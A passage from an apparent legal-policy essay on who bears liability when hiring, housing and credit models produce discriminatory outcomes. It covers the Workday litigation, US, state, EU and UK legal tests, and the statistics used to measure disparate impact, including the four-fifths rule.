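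The plaintiffs have had trouble getting evidence of who decided what. On 29 May a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also held that Workday does not control its customers' data on applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some outside organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were meanwhile telling them to get the data from Workday. An applicant trying to trace a decision can easily be sent back and forth in this way.

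On 14 September the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). After the June ruling the company had gone further, saying that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

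Workday filed its fullest answer on 10 November, opposing the class and asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer chooses whether to switch on the features and how to configure them, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. Workday also says that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation.

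Its most interesting argument compares the plaintiffs' applications to 112 employers that had switched on one of the features with their applications to nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' statements report the same results from both groups, rejection or silence. This makes it harder to blame the AI for a particular rejection, but it is weaker as a defence of the tools. Most applications fail anyway, so a feature could considerably lower older applicants' chances and most of the plaintiffs would still see the same results. Testing for this would require comparing how often older and younger applicants succeeded with the features on and off.

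Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

### Whether the agent theory will last

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley's agent theory in a brief in April 2024. It has since withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring, as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court also told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. These changes appear to leave the theory without much support.

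*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that this reading of "agent" never depended on deference to the agency. The statute uses the words "any agent" without defining them. In *Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses an established common-law term without defining it, courts should apply the term's common-law meaning. Under *Loper Bright*, judges look for a statute's best meaning by ordinary interpretation, which for "agent" leads back to the common law. Lin's orders on the agent question did not rely on deference either. This part of the argument is convincing.

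At common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control. Control is the harder part to establish, because an employer cannot see inside Workday's model, let alone direct it. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it, and that the employer has this right because it can cancel the contract, switch features off or overrule a result. That test seems too easy to meet, since a customer can cancel a spreadsheet subscription too. Workday differs from the spreadsheet company because of the task that employers allegedly handed over to it, and Lin's reasoning rests mainly on that.

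Where a tool only makes recommendations, Chang would ask whether recruiters really consider them or just rubber-stamp them. If recruiters almost never overrule the tool, the vendor is an agent. This is the right question, but as with Firm A, interpreting the override rate also requires checking whether there was anything to overrule.

Chang is also reassured by the agreement of "three independent drafters": Lin, the Californian regulators who wrote a similar definition of "agent" into state rules in October 2025, and Mobley's lawyers. But the regulators finished their text after Lin's order, and Mobley's lawyers are not independent of the case they are arguing. The theory has survived in one trial court, and a higher court could still reject it.

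### Other courts on scores and suppliers

In 2023, a trial judge in Connecticut reached a different result about a tenant-screening company in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had been severely disabled in an accident, to move into her flat. The landlord's screening product, CrimSAFE, flagged a criminal record for Mikhail based on a shoplifting charge that had never led to a conviction. After a trial, the judge held that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act because the landlord had chosen which kinds of record to flag and decided what to do about them. The plaintiffs appealed, so the ruling is more useful for its reasoning than as settled law.

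The Connecticut ruling may not conflict with *Mobley*. A product that applies the landlord's own list of offences is fairly similar to the spreadsheet in Lin's example. The Connecticut judge had also heard evidence, while Lin was assuming the complaint to be true. The reasoning is less convincing if the landlord's staff see only a flag and not the record behind it, since they have very little to review.

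The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on people. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the applicant had a poor score.

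The court, like Lin, was worried that applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to. The ruling means that a supplier cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just because somebody else sends the refusal letter. The court did not find that SCHUFA's scores were discriminatory. Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score is a question of fact, and figures on how often the lender overrides the score are an obvious way to answer it.

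A deployer may instead admit that it made the decision but say that the supplier had assured it the model was fair. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London considered a police force's use of facial recognition in public places. British public bodies have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality. The supplier said it had trained the software on a balanced range of faces, but withheld the details for commercial reasons. The court thought this understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier and had not taken reasonable steps to check for racial or sex bias themselves. Having an officer look at each match before acting on it did not satisfy the duty either.

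The police lost because they had not tried to find out whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. A private employer does not owe this duty, so an applicant could not bring the same claim against one. The employer would still be unwise to rely on a supplier's assurance without checking it.

### Statutes that rule out the excuse

Some American states now address the model defence directly. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A company in Workday's position could therefore continue to say that the recruiters made the decisions, because this disputes causation without claiming that the AI acted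 autonomously.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides that using the technology does not "excuse, justify, or provide a defense" for discrimination. It divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and it voids certain indemnities, which are contract terms that make one company cover another's losses. Chang relies on such terms to spread the cost of liability between vendors and employers. They can work well when both sides have lawyers and bargaining power, but a large developer could also use one to make a small employer pay for the developer's own discrimination. The developer would then have little reason to fix its model.

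Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using their reliance on an automated hiring tool as a defence to a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The state's human rights commission may, but need not, consider evidence that the employer tested the tool for bias, and testing does not guarantee protection.

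## Choosing the legal test the defence must meet

An organisation that accepts responsibility for a model's results may still have a good defence, but what it must show depends on which law the claimant uses.

Suppose a lender uses one credit model for mortgages and car loans. The model does not use race as an input and predicts default fairly well, but it rejects Black applicants twice as often as white ones. A Black applicant who is denied a mortgage can sue under the Fair Housing Act without proving intent to discriminate, and the lender will have to justify the model. If the same person is denied a car loan, the main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which a federal rule has limited to intentional discrimination since 21 July 2026. Unless a court overturns the rule, the lender can win if nobody has shown that it meant to discriminate.

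These were the main tests in early December 2026:

| Sector and law | Must the claimant prove intent? | Who proves what | What justifies a disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US jobs: race or sex (Title VII) | No | Claimant: the disparity, and any better alternative. Employer: the justification | The practice is job related and a business necessity |
| US jobs: age 40 and over (Age Discrimination in Employment Act) | No for employees; courts disagree about applicants | Claimant: the disparity. Employer: the justification | A reasonable factor other than age |
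| US housing, including mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | No | Claimant: a policy that causes the disparity, and any better alternative. Defendant: the justification | The policy is necessary for a valid interest |
| US credit (ECOA) | Yes, under a rule that two lawsuits challenge | Claimant: intent | No justification needed without intent |
| US hospitals with federal funding: race (Title VI) | Yes | Claimant: intent | No justification needed without intent |
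| New Jersey: jobs, housing and credit | No | Broadly as in federal housing law | The practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest |
| Illinois: AI at work | No | Claimant: a discriminatory effect | The AI provision names none |
| Texas: AI law | Yes | State attorney general: intent | No justification needed without intent |
| EU: indirect discrimination | No | Claimant: facts that suggest discrimination. Defendant: the justification, including the lack of a less harmful option | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |
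| UK: indirect discrimination | No | Broadly as in the EU | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |

### What the federal government has changed

In the US, Congress writes statutes, courts interpret them, and agencies issue regulations and choose which complaints to pursue. A president can redirect the agencies quickly but needs Congress to change a statute. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and to review the regulations that allow them. The order's effect varies a lot by sector.

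Employment law has changed least. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can take it out. The claimant normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, which would be hopeless with a model that has 400 entangled inputs. But the 1991 text lets the court treat the whole process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

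In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending complaints based on disparate impact alone. The workers who filed them can still sue, but they have to pay for their own investigation. If they win, they may get back pay and a court order, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination.

The same employer can also face two different tests over one rejection. The 58-year-old woman turned away without an interview might claim both sex and age discrimination. For the sex claim, the usual three steps apply, so she can still win by identifying a better alternative even if the employer justifies the model. For the age claim, the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that a reasonable method is enough even if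 other methods would have worked. A model that favours recent qualifications could therefore fail the test for sex discrimination but pass the one for age. She may also first have to argue that job applicants can bring the age claim at all, as *Mobley v. Workday* showed.

Disparate impact claims in housing rest on the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). A Dallas group argued that Texas had steered tax credits for low-income housing towards mostly Black neighbourhoods. By five votes to four, the court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it also limited them. According to a summary by the Department of Housing and Urban Development, HUD (2019), the claimant must identify a specific policy and show "robust causality" between it and the disparity. The policy must also be an "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barrier. The Dallas group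 later lost its case because it could not identify a policy that had caused the disparity.

HUD also has a regulation setting out the three-step burden of proof for housing. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete it and leave the subject to the courts, arguing that the case law had changed and that, after *Loper Bright*, judges would not defer to its reading of the statute. Tenants could still bring disparate impact claims without the regulation. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out that HUD does not call such claims legally invalid, and it could hardly do so after *Inclusive Communities*. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the regulation remains in force. Tenants are unlikely to get much help from HUD in using it, because in September 2025 HUD told its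 staff to put intentional discrimination first, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

The legal test has changed most in credit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims, and for decades the answer came mainly from a regulation. *Litigation Developments*, a newsletter from the law firm WBK, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote that regulation in April 2026 to state that ECOA does not provide for such claims. According to American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, federal regulators could no longer penalise a lender under the new rule for unintentional discrimination by an algorithm.

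Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought the first in Washington in May. The co-plaintiffs listed in the Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) include BLDS and SolasAI, which test models for discrimination and stand to lose business if lenders stop requesting those tests. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in federal court in Boston on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Neither case seems to have produced a ruling yet.

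HUD cites *Loper Bright* as a reason to delete a rule that helps claimants, but the same decision leaves judges free to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. ECOA would still protect a lender that acted in good faith in line with an official rule, even if a court later struck the rule down. It is unclear whether keeping a model with a large racial gap counts as acting "in line with" the new rule. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, so people seeking car loans, credit cards and business loans lose the most.

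For hospitals, the relevant change was to the regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Agencies could still pursue disparate-impact cases under their own regulations, but the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations in December 2025. The health department did the same on 24 July 2026, with immediate effect and without asking for comments, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

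A Black patient whom a model ranks too low for extra care can therefore no longer seek a federal investigation based on disparate impact. *Sandoval* had already removed the right to sue on that ground. Title VI does not cover disability, so a disabled patient would use the Rehabilitation Act. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court left room for some claims under that Act without proof of intent, where a practice denies disabled people meaningful access.

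### Whether the retreat is justified

The best argument for these changes is that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to discriminate to avoid it. A lender that fears a lawsuit over its figures may approve more applicants of one race until the figures look right, which is itself disparate treatment. In an August 2026 proposal to change its own Title VI rules, HUD (2026) complains that the law then seems both to forbid and to require the same conduct. It adds that an organisation may not know about a disparity until it pays for an investigation, and that the racial categories used to measure disparities are arbitrary. The Supreme Court has taken the worry about quotas seriously, even in *Inclusive Communities*, where it upheld this kind of claim. The worry has some force for models, because a developer can give each race its own cut-off with one line of code.

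There is also a legal argument for limiting liability to intentional discrimination, though its strength varies by statute. It is strong for Title VI, because the Supreme Court had already read the statute to prohibit only intentional discrimination, and the old regulations forbade conduct that the statute permits. It is respectable for ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and lacks the wording about effects that the court relied on in the housing case. It is weak for housing and employment, where the Supreme Court and Congress respectively have settled that liability does not require intent.

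The executive order's description of the law is much less convincing. According to the order, any difference in outcomes creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination". HUD similarly says its own past rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes varied. But the 2013 regulation used the usual three steps, so a difference in outcomes was never enough by itself. Defendants face a real burden at the second step, but the Dallas group lost at the first.

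Opponents also say that discrimination persists. Rouzer cites a New York attorney general's report that applicants of colour were more likely to be denied mortgages regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This suggests a problem but doesn't identify it, because lenders also consider factors that aren't always in the data such studies use. The first lawsuit makes the more damaging allegation, quoted in American Banker, that the CFPB itself acknowledged the amendments were likely to increase credit discrimination. Some of the industry also objects. In comments to HUD, the National Association of Realtors called disparate impact in housing settled law and asked HUD to keep using it, particularly against local governments whose policies limit property rights (NAR, 2026).

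The main objection to an intent test for the model defence is practical. Most of the ways bias enters a model need no intent, so an honest lender with a badly biased model would nearly always win. The lender would also have little reason to look for bias, because not knowing about it would be almost a complete defence, and worrying test results could only help the claimant. A disparate impact test makes it risky for a lender never to check its model, because a claimant may check it instead.

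### HUD's 2019 defences for models

During the first Trump administration, HUD nearly wrote the model defence into federal law. On 19 August 2019 it proposed to replace its 2013 regulation, which it thought was inconsistent with *Inclusive Communities*. Commenters had asked for a safe harbour for the increasingly complicated models that insurers and lenders used. If a claimant blamed a defendant's model for a disparity, the proposed rule would have let the defendant defeat the claim in any one of three ways.

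1. **Inputs.** The defendant lists the material factors in the model and shows that none relies in any material part on a substitute or close proxy for a protected characteristic. It also shows that the model predicts credit risk or something similarly valid.
2. **Third party.** The defendant shows that a recognised third party that determines industry standards produced, maintained or distributed the model. The defendant must not have chosen the inputs or methods, and must be using the model as the third party intended.
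3. **Expert.** The defendant shows that a neutral outsider has analysed the model, found it statistically sound and accurate, and found no close proxies among its factors.

HUD's general reason was that models can be an "invaluable tool" for extending credit to people whom lenders had underserved, and that defendants needed guidance on how to defend them. It justified the third-party defence by arguing that a landlord who buys a standard score may have no access to the factors behind it, and so cannot defend them even if they are sensible. It also argued that a tenant who wins against the developer removes the model from the whole industry, rather than from one company.

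HUD denied creating a special exemption. It allowed claimants to rebut the defence by showing that a factor did correlate with a protected characteristic, that the defendant had misused a standard model, or that the expert was not neutral or had done an incomplete analysis.

The proposal drew about 45,758 comments. Critics objected that the inputs defence let defendants clear factors one at a time, although factors that look harmless alone can together act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The third-party defence was based on the assumption that the developer would be easy to sue. But a developer can reply that it only supplies information and the landlord decides, which is roughly how CoreLogic won at trial in Connecticut. If the landlord's defence and the developer's reply both succeed, the tenant has nobody left to sue. The expert defence relied on a neutral expert, but the defendant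 would choose and presumably pay that expert.

A defendant could raise these defences in a motion to dismiss, before the claimant had any right to see its documents. The claimant would have had to find the flaw in an analysis of a model that only the defendant could examine. Under another clause, nobody had to collect data on race, and a court could not hold the lack of such data against a defendant. A landlord could therefore have won without anyone counting how many Black applicants the model turned down.

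HUD also made a mistake in presenting each defence as proof that the model had not caused the disparity. An accurate model with no close proxies can still cause a disparity, for example by rejecting people with low savings in a city where Black residents have less money. Accuracy is a reason to think the disparity is justified, which is decided at the second step. By treating accuracy as evidence about cause, HUD would have let the defendant win at the first step, before anyone asked about less discriminatory alternatives.

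HUD dropped all three defences from its final rule of 24 September 2020. It conceded that they were unnecessarily broad, and thought it premature to write rules for algorithms while the technology and the law were still developing. It replaced them with a defence for any policy meant to predict an outcome. The defendant could win by showing that the predicted outcome did not fall more heavily on the protected group than on similarly situated people outside it, unless the claimant could show that a less discriminatory policy would work as well without materially greater cost.

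The replacement test compares borrowers' default rates. If a lender's model is too strict with Black applicants, only unusually safe ones will get loans, and they should default less often than white borrowers. If they default just as often, the model was probably not too strict. This reasoning can fail because those rates are averages.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whom its model scores above 10%. The model is right about white applicants. It ignores years of rent paid on time, though, and as a result overstates every Black applicant's risk by two percentage points. The lender makes 1,000 loans to each group:

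- Of the white borrowers, 800 have a true risk of 2% and 200 have a true risk of 9%. About 34 will default, or 3.4%.
- Of the Black borrowers, 500 have a true risk of 2% and 500 have a true risk of 7%. About 45 will default, or 4.5%.

The lender turned away every Black applicant with a true risk of 9%, because the model scored them at 11%, while lending to white applicants who were equally risky. It still appears to have a defence, because Black borrowers default more often. Comparing borrowers with the same score would expose the error, because among those scored at 9%, white borrowers default 9% of the time and Black borrowers 7%. Perhaps a court would have read "similarly situated" to require that comparison.

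No court had the chance to apply the rule, because a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked it the day before it was due to take effect. The judge found that the challengers were likely to prove it arbitrary. HUD reinstated the 2013 test in March 2023 but now proposes to delete that regulation. A landlord can still argue that the model uses harmless inputs, that a reputable company built it or that an expert approved it. A judge can weigh these points as evidence, but none of them wins the case automatically.

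### New Jersey, Illinois and Texas

State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

New Jersey went further in December 2025, when its civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate impact rules under the state's discrimination law. The rules cover employers, landlords and lenders, and specifically address automated decision tools. The lender in the opening example could therefore defeat a federal claim over a car loan and still have to justify the same model to a New Jersey court.

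To prevent this, the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. This is the quota argument again, and it looks weaker against a mortgage rule than it might elsewhere because the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims over housing. Lenders can also often narrow a gap by race-neutral means, such as counting rent payments. The executive order is a broader threat to the states because it asks the US Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules.

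Illinois has a shorter provision aimed at AI. Since January 2026, an employer there breaks the state's Human Rights Act if it uses AI that "has the effect of" subjecting workers to discrimination in decisions such as hiring and promotion, or uses postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The provision does not mention business necessity. An employer would surely argue that "discrimination" already implies a lack of justification, and courts will have to decide whether it does.

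Texas took the opposite approach in an AI law that came into force on the same day. The law forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. A company that did not know what its model was doing would therefore have a strong defence. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem.

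Texas's AI law adds a prohibition without removing any, so a rejected applicant in Dallas can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII or the state's older employment statute. Colorado's SB 26-189 shows that a state can also legislate against using a model's output as an excuse.

### Objective justification in Europe and Britain

Indirect discrimination under European law does not require intent. If an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the defendant must justify it objectively by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim, such as a lender's aim of avoiding bad loans, through appropriate and necessary means. A model that barely predicts default is not appropriate, and even one that predicts it well may be unnecessary if the lender could have achieved nearly the same result with less harm to the group.

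In the US, the claimant must find a less discriminatory alternative, usually without access to the model or its data, whereas in Europe the defendant must prove, as part of its defence, that none exists. A lender that has a useful model but never looked for alternatives might therefore win in an American court because the claimant could not find one. In Europe it ought to lose, although judges differ in how closely they examine whether there was an alternative.

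EU directives forbid race and sex discrimination both at work and in the supply of goods and services, but they cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. National laws often fill the gap. Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, covers services too. It applies a similar test, under which the practice must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but it lets financial firms take age into account when they assess risk using relevant and reliable information.

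*Essop v Home Office* (2017), a UK Supreme Court decision about a skills test, may turn out to be one of the most useful cases for disputes about models. The Home Office required staff who wanted promotion to pass the test. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could work out why. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. They had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. The employer could then try to justify the test, or show that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up. An applicant who can't explain why a model scores older women lower is in much the same position as the claimants.

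#### The Danfoss rule

European judges dealt with unexplained scores as early as 1989. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for things like flexibility, training and seniority. Staff knew what they earned but not how the company had calculated it. Their union showed that men's average pay was 6.85% higher than women's. A woman could not tell which criterion had disadvantaged her, so she would have lost under ordinary rules of proof.

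The European Court of Justice held that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows, across a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average. In practice, the employer would have to explain how it applied each criterion. The court added that if supplements for good work systematically went to men, the employer must have applied that criterion wrongly, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. The same reasoning could apply to a company that trains a model on managers' ratings.

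The rule is a strong answer to the defence that nobody can explain the score, because it holds the lack of an explanation against the employer. However, it concerns pay, so applying it to a hiring or credit model requires an argument by analogy. It also requires group averages, which a union can collect but a single rejected applicant usually can't. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant in Germany asked an employer for information about the person it had hired. The court held that she had no right to the information, but that a national judge could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

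#### Svea Ekonomi

Objective justification is normally available only for indirect discrimination. If a model uses a protected characteristic itself, European law generally treats the result as direct discrimination, and the model's accuracy is no defence unless the characteristic is age.

The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments. The company's scoring method compared him with statistics on people who shared his sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men defaulted more often than women, and Finnish speakers more often than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish.

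In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. It ordered the company to stop using the method and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The statistics may well have been correct, but they were about other men, and the company had not properly examined this man's own income and finances.

Under this decision, a lender cannot answer a complaint of direct sex discrimination by proving that sex predicts default. In the United States, ECOA also forbids lenders to score applicants by sex. The decision does not ban credit scoring altogether, because a score built from the applicant's own debts and payment history would have raised a question of indirect discrimination at most, and the lender could have tried to justify it.

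#### The AI Act timetable

The EU's AI Act will add duties that apply before anyone complains of discrimination. Its list of high-risk AI systems includes those that employers use to recruit and manage staff, those that assess people's creditworthiness, and some that decide access to healthcare or emergency treatment. The list does not name private tenant screening. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Deployers must keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

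These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a rejected applicant in Europe has to rely on discrimination and data protection law, which the delay does not affect. Even once they apply, a company that has met every duty in the Act can still lose a discrimination claim, because a well-documented model can put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

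## Measuring whether outcomes differ between groups

A disparate impact claim begins with a gap in outcomes between groups, and showing that gap requires measuring each group's outcomes. The measurement also matters under an intent test, because a large unexplained gap can be evidence of discriminatory intent.

Before comparing groups, the two sides have to agree on a pool of people, a stage of the process and a favourable outcome. The choice of outcome can change how large the difference looks. If a landlord accepts 98% of white applicants and 96% of Black applicants, the acceptance rates look almost the same, but the landlord refuses Black applicants at twice the rate.

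### Rates, ratios and chance

Suppose a lender approves 300 of its 1,000 Black applicants and 2,000 of its 4,000 white applicants. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome, here 30% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, here 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, so a Black applicant is 60% as likely as a white applicant to get a loan. The difference between the rates, 20 percentage points, is also useful because it shows that 200 more Black applicants would have got loans at the white rate.

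These figures take no account of luck. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the lender treated both groups alike. The usual version divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap to expect from chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both groups combined (2,300 out of 5,000, or 46%). The standard error is 1.76 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points gives a z of about 11.4. Chance produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in 20, and practically never produces one of 11.4.

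If the lender had approved 3 of 10 Black applicants and 20 of 40 white ones, the ratio would still be 0.60, but z would be only about 1.1. Chance would produce a gap that big at least a quarter of the time. Approving one more Black applicant would raise the ratio to 0.80. The lender can't treat this low z as proof of fairness, though, because ten Black applicants are too few to provide strong evidence for or against a difference.

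| Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Ratio | z | Likely range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 4,000 | 0.60 | 11.4 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 3 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.22 to 1.62 |
| 450 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 4,000 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| 490,000 of 1,000,000 | 500,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 14.1 | 0.977 to 0.983 |

The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The table doesn't show what causes the gap. Checking whether the gap remains among equally qualified applicants is part of assessing the model's accuracy.

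### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for comparing groups' selection rates. The agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but not a rate above that threshold (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A smaller gap can still count as evidence if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant.

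Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, complain that these exceptions hedge the rule "to the point of meaninglessness". That seems harsh, because a fixed threshold needs exceptions. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed soon after the agencies announced the rule that it can lead to large errors in both directions. If a lender has 10 Black and 40 white applicants and gives each a 50% chance of approval, the Black approval rate will fall below four-fifths of the white rate about one time in four by chance. The third row of the table shows the opposite error, since a ratio of 0.90 passes even though chance would rarely produce the gap.

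A ratio below 0.80 does not prove a violation, and there can still be a violation when the ratio is higher. The four-fifths rule was written for employment, although lenders often use it too. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools report much the same ratio.

The rule's official status in late 2026 is odd. On 9 June the Justice Department concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers to make decisions by race. It also acknowledged that the Guidelines are "still in effect". On 24 June, White House regulatory staff renewed the data collection under the Guidelines until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

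The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. The federal personnel office had already removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

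Repeal would have a limited effect, because Title VII has never mentioned the four-fifths rule and private claimants can still sue. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says that courts continue to cite the Guidelines as the standard approach, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind those courts. The Department also accepts that statistics can help to prove intentional discrimination, so employers would have a reason to calculate selection rates even if its view of the law prevailed.

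#### Significance in very large datasets

Significance tests are less useful when a model scores millions of people, because with enough applicants almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The gap in the table's last row is one percentage point, a twentieth of the gap in the first row, yet z is higher.

The case law doesn't settle how to treat small but statistically significant differences. In *Albemarle Paper* (1975), the Supreme Court required a racial pattern "significantly different" from that of the applicant pool but, as Scherer and colleagues point out, did not say whether it meant statistically significant. They would replace significance tests with a flexible test of reasonableness, arguing that significance tests have little practical value with so much data. But in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to require a gap of any particular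 size. Black police officers had failed a hair test for cocaine about 1.3% of the time, and white officers just under 0.3%. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the difference was statistically significant and some officers had lost their jobs.

A ratio of 0.98 may be a weak reason to condemn a model, but in the table it represents 10,000 people without loans. It is better to report the ratio with its likely range and the number of people affected than to argue over z alone. A "reasonableness" test without numbers would give judges little basis for a decision.

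### Counting the wrong people

Defendants and claimants can both get these sums right and still mislead, usually because they chose the wrong pool or stage.

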